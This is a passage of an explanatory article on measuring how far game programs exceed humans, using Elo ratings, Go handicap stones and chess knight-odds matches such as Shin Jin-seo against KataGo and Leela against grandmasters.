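# Measuring strength above the best human with odds and handicap matches

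## Why a perfect record does not show how strong a player is

In a handicap match, the stronger side accepts an agreed disadvantage, such as a missing piece or less time to think, so that the weaker side has a real chance of winning. Chess and Go players have used handicaps (called "odds" in chess) for centuries to make lopsided games worth playing. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo beat the top Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). Programs have improved so much since then that a human who plays a leading one on even terms almost always loses. Those losses cannot show whether the program is slightly or enormously better. The main tools for measuring the difference are handicaps, ratings and restrictions on computing power.

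### The Elo formula

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, a number set so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. After each game, the system subtracts the player's expected score from the actual score, multiplies the difference by a constant K and adds the result to the player's rating. A favourite with an expected score of 0.76 therefore gains 0.24 × K points by winning and loses 0.76 × K points by losing.

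The rating formula uses only the differences between players' ratings. As *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) points out, adding 500 points to everybody's rating would not change any prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it.

A player's performance rating is the rating at which their expected score against given opponents would equal their actual score. It comes from solving the formula for the player's rating. For a player who takes a fraction p of the points from opponents with average rating R, it is R + 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)). Ismail (2023), in *Performance rating in chess, tennis, and other contexts*, gives the example of a win and a draw against opponents who average 2700, which is 75% of the points and a performance rating of 2891.

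The international chess federation (FIDE) converts scores into rating differences with a printed table instead of the formula. The last column below uses values from its regulations (FIDE, 2023).

| Rating difference D | Expected score of the stronger player | Points won per point lost | Difference in FIDE's table for that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 | 102 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 | 202 |
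| 400 | 0.91 | 10 | 383 |
| 600 | 0.97 | 32 | 538 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 | 677 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 316 | 800 (listed for a score of 1.00) |

The expected score flattens out quickly as the rating advantage grows. Going from 0 to 200 rating points of advantage adds 26 game points per 100 games, while going from 800 to 1,000 adds less than one. The two conversions agree almost exactly for close matches, but at a score of 99% they differ by more than 120 rating points. The formula follows a logistic curve and FIDE's table lies close to a normal (bell) curve, a mismatch that *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a set of University at Buffalo course notes, counts among Elo's "fudges". In a very one-sided match, a good part of the estimated rating gap therefore comes from the choice of curve.

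### One hundred wins out of one hundred

If a program wins all 100 games of a match, p is 1, so the formula divides by zero and the performance rating is undefined. FIDE's regulations describe the rating difference in this case as "necessarily indeterminate" and use a notional 800 points. Ismail shows that under this convention, one win against a 2700-rated opponent gives a performance rating of 3500, the same as five wins out of five.

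The record does support a lower bound on the program's win rate. If its true chance of winning each game were 95%, a run of 100 wins would happen only about six times in a thousand, so a win rate that low is hard to believe. The smallest win rate that would produce the run at least 5% of the time is 0.05^(1/100), or 97.05%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same bound for small medical trials in which no patient has suffered a side effect. After n patients and no events, the upper limit on the event rate is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. If the event is a failure to win, the upper limit after 100 games is about 3%.

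A win rate of 97% corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points. If the games are independent and neither side changes during the match, the result shows that the program is at least about 600 points stronger, but the true gap could be 700 points or 3,000.

A longer winning streak raises the lower bound on a player's rating lead only slowly. The bound is about 180 points after 10 straight wins, about 600 after 100 and about 1,000 after 1,000, so each further tenfold increase in games adds roughly 400 points. Establishing a lead of at least 2,000 points would take around 300,000 straight wins, and even that would not give an upper bound.

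Ismail proposes rating a perfect score at the level where the player would have had a 75% chance of achieving it. Bobby Fischer's 20 consecutive wins in 1970–71, against opponents averaging 2705, then give a rating of 3441. This method works well for ranking streaks against each other, but it is weaker as a measurement of Fischer's strength because the 75% is a convention. The same streak gives about 3290 with 50% and about 3020 with the 5% used for the lower bound above, and Fischer's games cannot show which rating is right.

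A near-perfect score is also a poor guide to strength, because the Elo formula predicts very one-sided games badly. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, reports figures from the chess statistician Jeff Sonas on 199 games in which players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. Every gap was larger than 600 points, so FIDE's table predicts a score of 98% or more. The favourites scored 192 points, or 96.5%. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a gap of about 575 points, which is smaller than the actual gap in any of the games. Presumably even grandmasters have bad days, and when games are this one-sided, the score mostly reflects how often those days occur.

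FIDE faced the same problem in its own ratings. It used to count any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400, so a grandmaster with K = 10 gained at least 0.8 points for beating anyone. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, gained nine points from 11 wins over opponents rated as low as 1800. On October 1, 2025, FIDE removed the cap for the about 70 players rated 2650 and above. When one of them now beats someone rated 750 points lower, the expected score is 100%, so the winner's rating does not change.

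### What "superhuman" usually means

Researchers who call a program superhuman have usually shown that it is stronger than the best humans, but not by how much. A careful recent example is *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026). Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players raise armies on a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's general. The researchers trained an agent for seven days by having it play against itself, then entered it on the game's public ladder from April 8 to June 8, 2026. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%) and came first in all ten weekly standings. In a record extending to September, it beat the player the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67, and the other top-rated human by 32 to 18.

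A ladder leader may just be on a good run, so Straka and colleagues recomputed every player's Elo rating from all 173,776 ranked games of the period. They then rebuilt the two months 20,000 times by drawing whole days at random, with repeats, and counted how often another player tied with the agent or finished ahead of it. This happened in 0.3% of the resamples with an Elo K-factor of 10, the value FIDE uses for strong established players, in 6% with a K-factor of 20, and in 25% with a K-factor of 40.

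The agent's lead hardly changed across the three settings (154, 137 and 156 points). The settings differ in how many recent games a rating reflects, which is roughly 400/K. At K = 40 that is about ten games, and among more than 14,000 players somebody will often have just had ten very good ones. K = 10 seems fairer for an agent that has played over a thousand games, and the ratings at that setting, together with the head-to-head results, are strong evidence that the agent is better than any human on the ladder.

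The size of its lead is much less certain, and can be estimated only because humans still win some games. By the Elo formula, 189–67 implies a lead of about 180 points over one top player, and 32–18 implies about 100 over the other. Straka and colleagues also fitted a curve to the agent's results to estimate the rating of an opponent it would beat half the time. On the site's own scale, where the best human stood at about 109, the estimate was 132, with a plausible range of 120 to 151. When they used only the games against opponents rated 90 or above, the estimate became 123 and the range 108 to 217, which runs from about the best human's rating to about twice that. A stronger agent would lose fewer games, so its lead would be even harder to estimate.

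### Making the result uncertain again

A match measures a rating difference most precisely when either player has a good chance of winning. If two players split 100 games evenly, with no draws, the standard error on the rating difference is about 35 points. If one player wins 99 of the 100, the standard error is about 175 points, and reducing it to 35 would take about 2,500 games at the same win rate. The choice between a logistic and a normal curve for converting scores to ratings also matters little when scores are near 50%.

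One can measure the gap between two players by weakening the stronger one until each scores 50%. The handicap needed is the break-even handicap, which gives the gap in units that players understand, such as a knight or three stones.

Another approach uses no handicap and instead places intermediate players between the strong player and the humans, with each player close enough in strength to the next that the stronger one still loses a fair number of games. Adding the estimated differences in strength gives the total difference, but the errors in those estimates also accumulate.

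Testers can also measure the gap in strength by cutting the stronger side's time or computing power, or raising the weaker side's, until the two tie. The result is a multiple, such as "ten times the thinking time".

This last method suits programs because one can set exactly how much computing they do for each move. Plaat describes an engine, a program that plays a board game, as having two parts: a search function that looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function that scores how good each position is. In recent engines, the evaluation function is usually a trained neural network. In the kind of search that AlphaGo made famous, each step is called a playout. The engine follows a line of moves to a position it has not yet examined, evaluates it, and adjusts its estimates for the moves that led there. An engine limited to 100 playouts per move examines about 100 positions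 before choosing, and one with 10,000 looks much further. Human thinking can't be limited this precisely, so human matches rely on clocks and changes to the starting position.

### Handicaps before computers

In chess the stronger player most often gives up material, anything from a pawn to the queen. The weaker player may instead get extra moves at the start, more time on the clock, or a win if the game is drawn. Players also combine these handicaps. In "pawn and move", which was common in the nineteenth century, the stronger player plays Black, so moves second, and starts without the pawn in front of the king's bishop.

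Odds games were common in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when people played for stakes and a master had to give an amateur some reason to bet. François-André Philidor, the leading player of the eighteenth century, gave odds in most of his games. Odds also served as the first rating system. Players called an amateur a "rook player" or a "pawn and move player", after the handicap at which that amateur would break even against a master. The custom faded as chess clocks made it easy to give time instead, and as players lost interest in games that began from a theoretically lost position.

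Some players still convert between odds and ratings. In *Human odds games*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who has long experience of odds games, estimates that in fairly fast games he breaks even with players rated about 1800 when he gives knight odds, 1600 when he gives rook odds and 1000 when he gives queen odds. These are one player's rules of thumb, and he warns that much depends on the time limit. Pav (2025) took a statistical approach, using several years of games from the online server Lichess to estimate what each piece is worth and how much material would level a game between players of different skill.

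Go has a finer scale. The weaker player takes Black and places handicap stones, traditionally two to nine, before White's first move. Among amateurs, each rank is worth about one stone, so a player four ranks stronger gives four. Players make smaller adjustments with komi, the points White receives for moving second, normally 6.5 or 7.5. When the difference is one rank, White usually gives up the komi. Perhaps half of all Go games involve a handicap, whereas serious chess tournaments have almost none.

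In some ten-game matches between Japanese professionals, called jūbango, the results set the handicap. A player who fell four wins behind had to accept easier terms for later games, such as taking Black, and so moving first, in two games out of three. These matches predate komi, the points White now gets for moving second, so Black kept the full advantage of the first move. Between about 1930 and 1960, these matches were among the most prestigious in Japanese Go. Each change of terms pushed the results back towards an even score, and the final terms gave a rough measure of the gap in strength.

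In November 2026, the leaders of the AI company OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Such limits require a way to measure the gap between the two.

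## Handicap stones: professional Go players against programs

Professional Go players can no longer beat the best programs on even terms, but they sometimes win with a few handicap stones. Judging by the results so far, the handicap that makes the games even ranges from about two stones to about five, depending on the player, the program and the time limits.

### What a stone is worth

Go players count territory in points, so a head start in stones also has a value in points. At the start of an even game, the player to move is about 7 points ahead, an advantage that komi cancels. If Black passed on the first move, White would be about 7 points ahead instead, so Black would lose about 14 points by passing. An extra stone gains as much as a pass by the opponent, so it is also worth about 14 points. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, gives the same figure for a full stone in an interview with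 Lantz, who writes the blog Donkeyspace.

A "two-stone" handicap is worth about one and a half stones. Black places two stones before White's first move, as if White had passed after Black's first move. In an even game, Black would also move first but would give White komi in return. The handicap therefore consists of one extra move plus the komi that Black no longer gives. Morse puts this at 18 to 18.5 points when White keeps half a point of komi to prevent draws. These figures are only approximate, since one and a half stones at 14 points each would be worth 21 points, and 18.5 points would imply a stone worth about 12.

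Komi can also take the place of stones. When Morse practises against KataGo, a leading open-source program written mainly by the American researcher David Wu, he takes Black and adds 35 points to his own score. *Go-Go-Go* (2026), which describes a version of Go without turns, replaces handicap stones with a central zone of any size that White cannot enter at first. Small handicap steps matter most for strong players. Morse says a one-point mistake is almost severe among the world's best, so a whole stone is a very large step.

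### How much one more stone changes the result

The point value measures how far ahead Black starts, but not how often Black wins. Counting wins at each handicap gives a misleading answer. Mori (2016), in *Estimating the Handicap Effect in the Go Game*, analysed 895,050 rated games by 47,348 players on the online server KGS. White won more often in games with larger handicaps, even though the stones help Black, because the players in those games differed more in skill and the stones did not fully make up for the difference.

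Mori separated the two effects with regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. KGS follows the usual rule of one stone per rank of difference. At a difference of one rank, White gets only half a point of komi, a setting called *sen*. But the server also keeps a finer rating that shows where a player stands within a rank.

Suppose a 1-dan player plays the weakest of the other 1-dan players, and then the strongest 1-kyu player, one rank down. The two opponents are almost equally good, but the first gets an even game and the second gets *sen*. A sudden difference in results between such games must therefore come mostly from the handicap.

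Let d be White's rank and r Black's finer rating, on the same scale. The server gives handicap level H when d − r is at least H and less than H + 1. As d − r rises within one level, Black gets weaker and White wins more often. When d − r reaches the next whole number, Black gets another step of handicap and White's chance of winning drops suddenly. Mori took the size of that drop as the effect of the extra handicap.

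| Change in handicap | Fall in White's chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Even game to *sen* | 25–30 |
| *Sen* to two stones | 30–45 |
| Two stones to three | 20–30 |
| Three stones to four | 20–50 |

The typical fall was about 30 percentage points. Mori suggests that the third stone has a smaller effect because White can still take an empty corner, where territory is easiest to make, in both two-stone and three-stone games. The range for the fourth stone is wide because the data contain fewer four-stone games.

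A fall in win rate from 65% to 35% is about 215 Elo points, which gives a rough conversion between stones and ratings. The conversion probably does not hold for professionals. Mori added the server's 100 top-rated players to the sample, but most of the players were amateurs, who often lose 14 points on the board through a single blunder. Professionals lose far fewer points through mistakes, so a head start of the same size should decide more of their games.

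The finer ratings are also imperfect. Mori had to recover them from the pixels of rating graphs, and in 2.9% of the games the recovered rating contradicted the handicap used. Mori excluded these games, which is valid only under certain conditions, and smaller errors near a boundary would go unnoticed.

### FineArt and HanDol

In January 2018, professionals received a two-stone handicap against FineArt, a program by the Chinese company Tencent, on the online server Fox. According to the International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones handicap*, FineArt won 30 of 34 such games after an upgrade on January 10. Ke Jie, who had lost 0–3 to AlphaGo the year before, lost one of them in 77 moves, while a full game usually takes more than 200.

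FineArt won 30 of 34 games (88%) while giving two stones, which corresponds to a lead of 350 Elo points even after the handicap. The approximate 95% interval for the win rate (Wilson's method) is 73% to 95%, so the lead could be from about 175 to 520 points. The break-even handicap for these professionals was therefore higher than two stones. At the amateur exchange rate, they would have needed one to two and a half more stones to break even, and perhaps fewer if a stone is worth more Elo among professionals.

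The games were casual, though. Morse says that players in FineArt's games on Fox get about one minute per move, and the program wins slightly less than 90% against the very best players and usually more than 90% against average professionals. After his loss, Ke Jie said that FineArt was as strong as he was when it gave him two stones, which would put his break-even handicap at about two.

FineArt lost a more serious game, however. In November 2018, Li Qincheng won a Tencent tournament by beating Ke Jie, then convincingly beat FineArt with two stones and, reportedly, two hours of thinking time. In the Go forum discussion *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT*, Uberdude (2018) argues that FineArt got into a bad early fight in which Li had a clear aim and could calculate how to achieve it, so the program had no chance to catch up slowly through better judgement. Uberdude also thought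 that a top professional playing for big money is a tougher opponent than the average one on Fox. Another forum member believed that Black still had to give White the usual 7.5 points of komi. If so, Li's head start was about 11.5 points instead of 18.5.

Lee Sedol had a similar reduced handicap in December 2019, when he played three games against HanDol, a Korean program that had come third in an international computer tournament that August. Smith (2019) reports in *Human vs AI handicap go* that Lee got an extra move at the start but still gave komi. He won the first game, so they played the second without a handicap, and he lost. He then lost the third with the original handicap.

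In the game that Lee won, HanDol overlooked a way for Lee to capture stones. Smith thought that professionals, and even strong amateurs, would very rarely make such a blunder. Regardless of the blunder, one win in two handicap games gives almost no information about the break-even point. The exact 95% interval for Lee's rating relative to HanDol's, with the handicap, runs from 760 Elo points below to 760 above.

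### A handicap that changes after every game

A fixed-handicap match gives the most information only if the organisers guess a handicap near the break-even point. The GreenSpot Open Test, held in Seoul on April 14, 2026, instead adjusted the handicap after each game. Seven professionals each played one game against the program GreenSpot. According to PR Newswire's announcement, *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (2026), the next player got one stone fewer after a human win and one more after a human loss, within limits of an even game and nine stones.

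The handicap goes up when the humans mostly lose and comes down when they mostly win. After enough games, it moves back and forth around the break-even point, so in most games either side could win. Psychologists use the same procedure, called a staircase, to find the faintest sound a person can hear.

Every professional received 2 million South Korean won for playing, plus a bonus for winning. The bonus was 1 million won at six stones and doubled for each stone removed, up to 16 million at two stones and 64 million in an even game. This gave players a reason to fight hard when the odds were against them. Each professional played only once, so none could gain by losing on purpose to get more stones in a later game.

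xela (2026), in *Code Name*, a thread on a Go forum, counted the results from the public game records. The human lost the only game at three stones and won the only game at four. At five stones the humans won one game out of three, and at six they won both. Only one order of games fits both this tally and the one-stone rule:

| Game | Handicap stones | Result for the professional | Bonus on offer (million won) |
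|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Loss | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | Win | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | Loss | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | Win | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | Win | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | Win | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | Loss (on time) | 8 |

The average handicap was 4.9 stones and the humans won four of the seven games, so the break-even handicap was probably about five stones, give or take one. There was no komi, so five stones gave Black a head start of about four and a half full stones, or 55 to 63 points, which is about three times the head start in a two-stone game.

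Seven games may have been too few for the staircase to settle on a handicap. The humans won three games in a row, then lost the last when the professional ran out of time. The players also differed in strength, so a strong player's win could lower the handicap for a weaker player. Before the event, xela expected a handicap of three or four stones, based on games between the professional Nakane and KataGo in 2024.

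### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The most serious handicap match so far took place in Seoul in July 2026, ten years after Lee Sedol played AlphaGo. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Morse considers Shin the strongest human player in history, and more dominant in Go than Magnus Carlsen is in chess.

Shin chose the handicap himself. Before the match, 이 (2026), in *“2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, reported that he thought beating a program in an even game was impossible and that three stones would probably favour him, but that two were worth a try. He would receive 50 million won per game and another 50 million for each win, plus a luxury car if he won at least two. All three games would be played whatever the score.

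Shin had five hours of thinking time in each game, followed by one overtime period of 30 seconds. KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds. It also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an automatically generated news brief, lists the hardware as four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. Morse says the organisers also did not turn on KataGo's handicap setting, which makes it play more aggressively against a weaker opponent.

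The handicap combined two stones with extra time. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course about the match, describes this combination as a way to give both sides roughly equal chances.

**Game 1 (July 17).** On its second turn, KataGo played an unusual move at a distance from one of Shin's corner stones. Shin took this as a sign that the program was choosing moves to exploit him instead of the best moves, and he played too defensively. As he lost ground, he felt forced to attack and started a fight in the centre that went badly. He resigned after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). Morse at first also took the strange move as evidence that the handicap setting was on. KataGo's search is slightly random, but Morse thinks the move was extremely unlikely with the setting off and cannot explain it.

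**Game 2 (July 19).** Shin tried a different plan and played the "flying knife" in the lower right corner. It is one of the longest and most complicated joseki, which are established corner sequences that give both sides a roughly equal result. He had memorised the correct moves by studying with KataGo. The sequence filled a large part of the board while he kept almost all of his head start, leaving KataGo less room to catch up.

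The middle of the game was much harder for him. KataGo attacked, and at one point Shin thought he would lose, although the lowest estimate of his winning chances that DoNews mentions is 89%. He survived the fight and won by 4.5 points after about 4 hours and 50 minutes. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, calls this the first win by any professional against KataGo in an official game. Morse thinks KataGo might have won with its handicap setting on. People who ran the program at home with more time to compute found different moves for it during the fight.

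In game 3 (July 21), KataGo changed its opening and the players mostly built territory, with no major mid-game fight. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), which cites the Korean news agency Yonhap, gives Shin's head start as 18.5 points and his initial winning chance as 99%. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves and took the match 2–1. Morse found no clear mistake in his play.

### Why the long sequences worked

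Against KataGo, a strong human usually loses points through many small errors. Morse describes errors of a fraction of a point that no human would notice, with an occasional larger one of about 3 points. With a head start of 18.5 points, Shin could lose an average of about 0.17 points per move over the roughly 110 moves he played in Game 3 before his lead was gone. He lost about 0.06 per move. In Game 2 he lost about 14 points over some 145 moves, or about 0.1 per move.

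Moves from a memorised sequence lose almost no points and still fill the board. If Shin could play 20 or 30 moves from memory, he had that many fewer in which to lose the points in his budget. Morse says Shin also gave up points on purpose in Game 3 to simplify the position, because he would lose fewer points later in a simple position.

KataGo's normal settings made this easier. The program evaluates a position without information about what its opponent has memorised. A complicated corner sequence would be a good choice against someone who had to work out every move at the board, but Shin knew it by heart. A human who was 18 points behind would probably have avoided the sequence and looked for something unfamiliar. After the match, Shin said that KataGo did not take risks even when it was behind.

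### What three games can show

Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* estimates the gap in strength by subtracting Shin's winning margins from his head start. The estimates are at least 18 points in Game 1, about 13.5 in Game 2 and about 7 in Game 3. It concludes that the gap depends on the human's style of play and is smaller in quiet games than in fights.

That may well be true, but final margins are a poor measure of it. A player who is ahead can give up points for safety, as Shin did, which makes the gap in strength look larger than it is. A program that is behind can risk a bigger loss for a better chance of winning, and if the gamble fails, the gap looks smaller. Morse calculates from the loss of only 7 points in Game 3 that Shin could have held KataGo to a close game with no handicap except the missing komi, but he says he doesn't believe it.

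Wins and losses do not have this problem, but the match had only three games. Shin's 2–1 score corresponds to a lead of 120 Elo points for him with the handicap. If his chance of winning each game was p, his chance of winning at least two of the three was 3p² − 2p³, which falls to 2.5% when p is 0.094. His chance of winning at most two was 1 − p³, which falls to 2.5% when p is 0.992. These two values of p are the ends of an exact 95% interval, which runs from a lead of about 390 Elo points for KataGo to a lead of about 830 for Shin, in both cases with the handicap.

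If Shin's chance of winning each game had been only 10%, like that of the professionals who played FineArt on Fox, he would have won two or more games less than 3% of the time. So the world's best player, with five hours to think and against a program on these settings, very probably does better at two stones than professionals do in fast online games.

The sponsors plan to repeat the match every year against whoever is then the top player. Morse has heard that next year they may turn on KataGo's handicap setting and let it calculate during the human's time, while keeping the handicap at two stones. If Shin won again, the organisers could reduce the handicap, perhaps to a game without komi. Adjusting the handicap after each match would be a slow staircase procedure, but if they change the settings and the handicap together, it will be hard to tell which change affected the result.

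### Two stones or five

The break-even handicap was about five stones in April and perhaps two in July, but the conditions were very different, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

| | GreenSpot test | Shin against KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | Seven professionals ranked about 313th to 446th in the world | The world number one |
| Human's time | 5 minutes, then three 30-second periods | 5 hours, then one 30-second period |
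| Program | Unreleased, meant for handicap games against humans | Public, with its handicap setting off |
| Hardware | One RTX 4090 card | Four RTX 3090 cards |
| Human results | 4 wins in 7 games, at three to six stones | 2 wins in 3 games, at two stones |

Time is probably a large part of the explanation. A player with 30 seconds per move can't check a complicated fight properly, and one of the seven professionals lost by running out of time. Shin could spend many minutes on a difficult position, as he needed to in Game 2, while KataGo had 20 seconds for every move.

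Shin could also prepare better. He had studied with KataGo for years and could test an opening at home against the same program. The professionals in April faced a program that nobody outside the project had seen, and the organisers did not announce the starting handicap until the day of the event. GreenSpot's developers also wanted to test an alternative to the ordinary method of training a program only against itself, so GreenSpot may have been better than KataGo at setting problems for humans.

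Differences in strength among the human players matter, but it is hard to say how much. If FineArt beats the very best professionals about 88% of the time and average ones about 92%, the two groups differ by about 80 Elo points. Those percentages are a rough reading of Morse's impression, but rank alone probably does not account for a gap of three stones. Slow games do not make up for a large difference in strength either. Aja Huang, an AlphaGo programmer and a strong amateur, said in 2018 that he had lost slow games with four stones against Master, a later version of AlphaGo than the one that played Lee Sedol.

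Because all of these conditions changed together, the two events can't show how many stones each condition was worth. An experiment could separate them by having the same professionals play the same program at two different time limits, with a separate staircase for each. Until someone does this, a break-even handicap means little without the name of the program and the time limits.

### How far programs are from perfect play

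Before programs became strong, professionals sometimes guessed how many stones they would need against a perfect player, or "God". In the thread that xela started, another forum member recalls that Go Seigen, the leading player of the mid-twentieth century, said the result would be uncertain with two stones, that he was quite sure he would win with three, and that he would bet his life on the game with four.

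Morse estimates that KataGo is within one full stone of perfection, or about 14 points. He calls even that generous and would be surprised if a perfect player gained more than about 7 or 8 points over a whole game. His main evidence is how close the games between top programs are. When KataGo plays itself or another leading program, the winner barely wins, and individual errors are often about a tenth of a point. In one game he thought KataGo had missed a clever move some 50 moves ahead, but the program's output showed that it had found the move and had chosen that line as the most complicated way to try to avoid a one-point loss.

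Close games are weaker evidence than they may seem, because two copies of a program have the same blind spots, and an error that both overlook does not change the score. The estimate of a tenth of a point per error also comes from programs like KataGo, which cannot count mistakes they don't recognise. Games between separately trained programs are a better test, although the leading ones use similar methods. Some of these hidden errors have been serious. KataGo used to misjudge certain encircled groups so badly that a weaker opponent could beat it, until its developers trained it on those positions. Shin's commentaries sometimes point out moves that he considers mistakes by KataGo.

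If Shin breaks even with KataGo at two stones, and KataGo is 7.5 to 14 points from perfection, then Shin is about 26 to 32.5 points from perfection. That is between two and a half and three stones by the values above, which is close to Go Seigen's guess. But this estimate assumes points add up across opponents, and both of its inputs are very uncertain. The break-even handicap is based on a three-game match in which Shin also had much more time than KataGo.

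The idea of taking stones from a perfect player also has a problem. A two-stone game is almost certainly lost for White if Black makes no serious mistake. Perfect play secures the best result a position allows, so when every move loses, it gives White no reason to prefer one move to another. A perfect player could minimize the losing margin, but the moves that do so might be easy for a human to answer. A program that sets traps for humans could then win from a handicap at which a perfect player would lose. Morse's estimate avoids part of this problem because he imagines a perfect player who does not know KataGo's weaknesses. A perfect player who did know them could presumably give KataGo more stones.

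## Missing pieces: grandmasters against chess engines

Chess engines can now beat the world's best players in fast games despite starting without a knight. In slow games, the handicap has to be smaller for the engine to win. Larry Kaufman, who runs the leading odds-giving programs on his home computers, estimates that a player rated about 2600 would be an even match for them in a slow game with an extra knight, and one rated about 2400 with an extra rook. The evidence consists of a few short matches, one tournament, a prize challenge and more than a million casual online games.

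FIDE's titles of grandmaster, international master and FIDE master usually require ratings of 2500, 2400 and 2300. A time limit of 15+10 gives each player 15 minutes for the game plus 10 seconds for every move. From fastest to slowest, the types of game are bullet, blitz (a few minutes a side), rapid (roughly 10 minutes to an hour) and classical.

### Komodo's matches, 2020 to 2022

Until 2022, a knight was too much for an engine to give a grandmaster at 15+10. Naphthalin (2024), in *Leela vs GM David Navara*, lists four such matches by the engine Komodo, which lost them all. David Smerdon won 5–1 in April 2020, Anthony Wirig won 6–3 in July 2021, and Eugene Perelshteyn and Ben Finegold each won 4–2 in January 2022. Smerdon recalls in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he won easily even though he blundered the extra piece back almost immediately in the first game.

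Kaufman explains in *Komodo vs. GM Lenderman match; "Almost a knight"* that a full knight had proved too large a handicap, so the organisers chose a smaller one for Komodo's 16-game match with Alex Lenderman in 2020. Komodo played without a knight but got other concessions in return.

Wirig, Perelshteyn and Finegold faced a newer version, Komodo Dragon, which played without a knight. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives the engine's combined score as three wins, eight draws and ten losses. That is 7 points out of 21, or one third, equivalent to a deficit of 120 Elo points. *Komodo Dragon vs. GM Perelshteyn*, a forum announcement, puts the ratings of the engine's earlier grandmaster opponents very close to 2500. If that holds for all three, Komodo Dragon performed at about 2380 at these odds.

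The engine also gave time odds. In Smith's forum thread *Komodo Dragon vs GM Ben Finegold knight odds match* (2022), Kaufman says Komodo Dragon used about a fifth of Finegold's time. Simulations had suggested that an engine a knight down gains almost nothing by thinking longer than it would in a blitz game. The result also depended on how the organisers counted draws. Komodo Dragon lost its match with Wirig 6–3 by normal scoring but won it under "Armageddon" scoring, where a draw counts as a win for one side.

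### Leela at knight odds

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine built around a neural network. In late 2023, volunteers began offering odds games against it on Lichess through automated accounts (bots). The first bots used an ordinary Leela network with contempt, a setting that makes the engine assume a weaker opponent. Since autumn 2024, the bots have used networks trained for odds games.

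**David Navara, March 2024.** Navara, the top Czech player, had a FIDE blitz rating of 2688. To prepare, he played through more than 250 of the bot's games by hand, according to *GM David Navara* by the grandmaster and commentator Sadler (2024). Navara set himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens, keep the position quiet, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock.

Exchanges help the side with more material because the extra piece becomes a larger share of what remains. Discussing later games in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) says it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4.

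Navara beat Leela 7–3. After winning the first two games at 5+3, he chose to shorten the time limit to give Leela a better chance. He scored 4.5 points in six games at 3+2, but only half a point in two games at 3+1.

In autumn 2024, Alex Lenderman, then rated about 2500, played 18 unofficial games at 15+10 against Leela's new network. Leela won 14, drew two and lost two, for a score of 83%. Komodo Dragon had scored 33% with the same handicap and time limit against players of about the same rating, so the improvement is worth about 400 Elo points. Lenderman reportedly started to play too fast after ten games, which may account for some of the difference.

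**Awonder Liang, December 2024.** Liang, rated 2687, played Leela at knight odds. Kaufman (2024) announced in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* that the first side to win six games would win the match. Play would start at 10+5, and Liang could ask for a different time limit after every two games. He won one game, drew seven and lost six, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The win and three of the draws came in the four slower games. He drew four and lost six of the ten games at 3+2.

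Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but at 3+2 Navara scored 75% against the old network and Liang scored 20% against the new one. The gap between those scores is equivalent to about 430 Elo points, close to the improvement in the Lenderman games. This estimate is rough because Navara played only six games and Liang ten, and Navara's preparation probably accounts for some of the gap.

In January 2025, Joel Benjamin played Leela in the first knight-odds match at a classical time limit, with eight games at 60 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, had been IBM's grandmaster consultant when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Leela was limited to 20,000 playouts per move and moved almost instantly.

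Benjamin won the first two games and took the match 4.5–3.5. In the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Kaufman says the team raised the limit to 30,000 playouts after the first day, which lengthened Leela's thinking time from about 1 second to 1.5. Leela then won one game and drew four, though he admits this could be a coincidence. Leela scored 50% without the king's knight and less without the queen's knight.

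The last column below applies the performance formula to each result. It estimates the rating at which a human would have broken even.

| Opponent | Rating | Time limit | Engine's score | Engine's performance without a knight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
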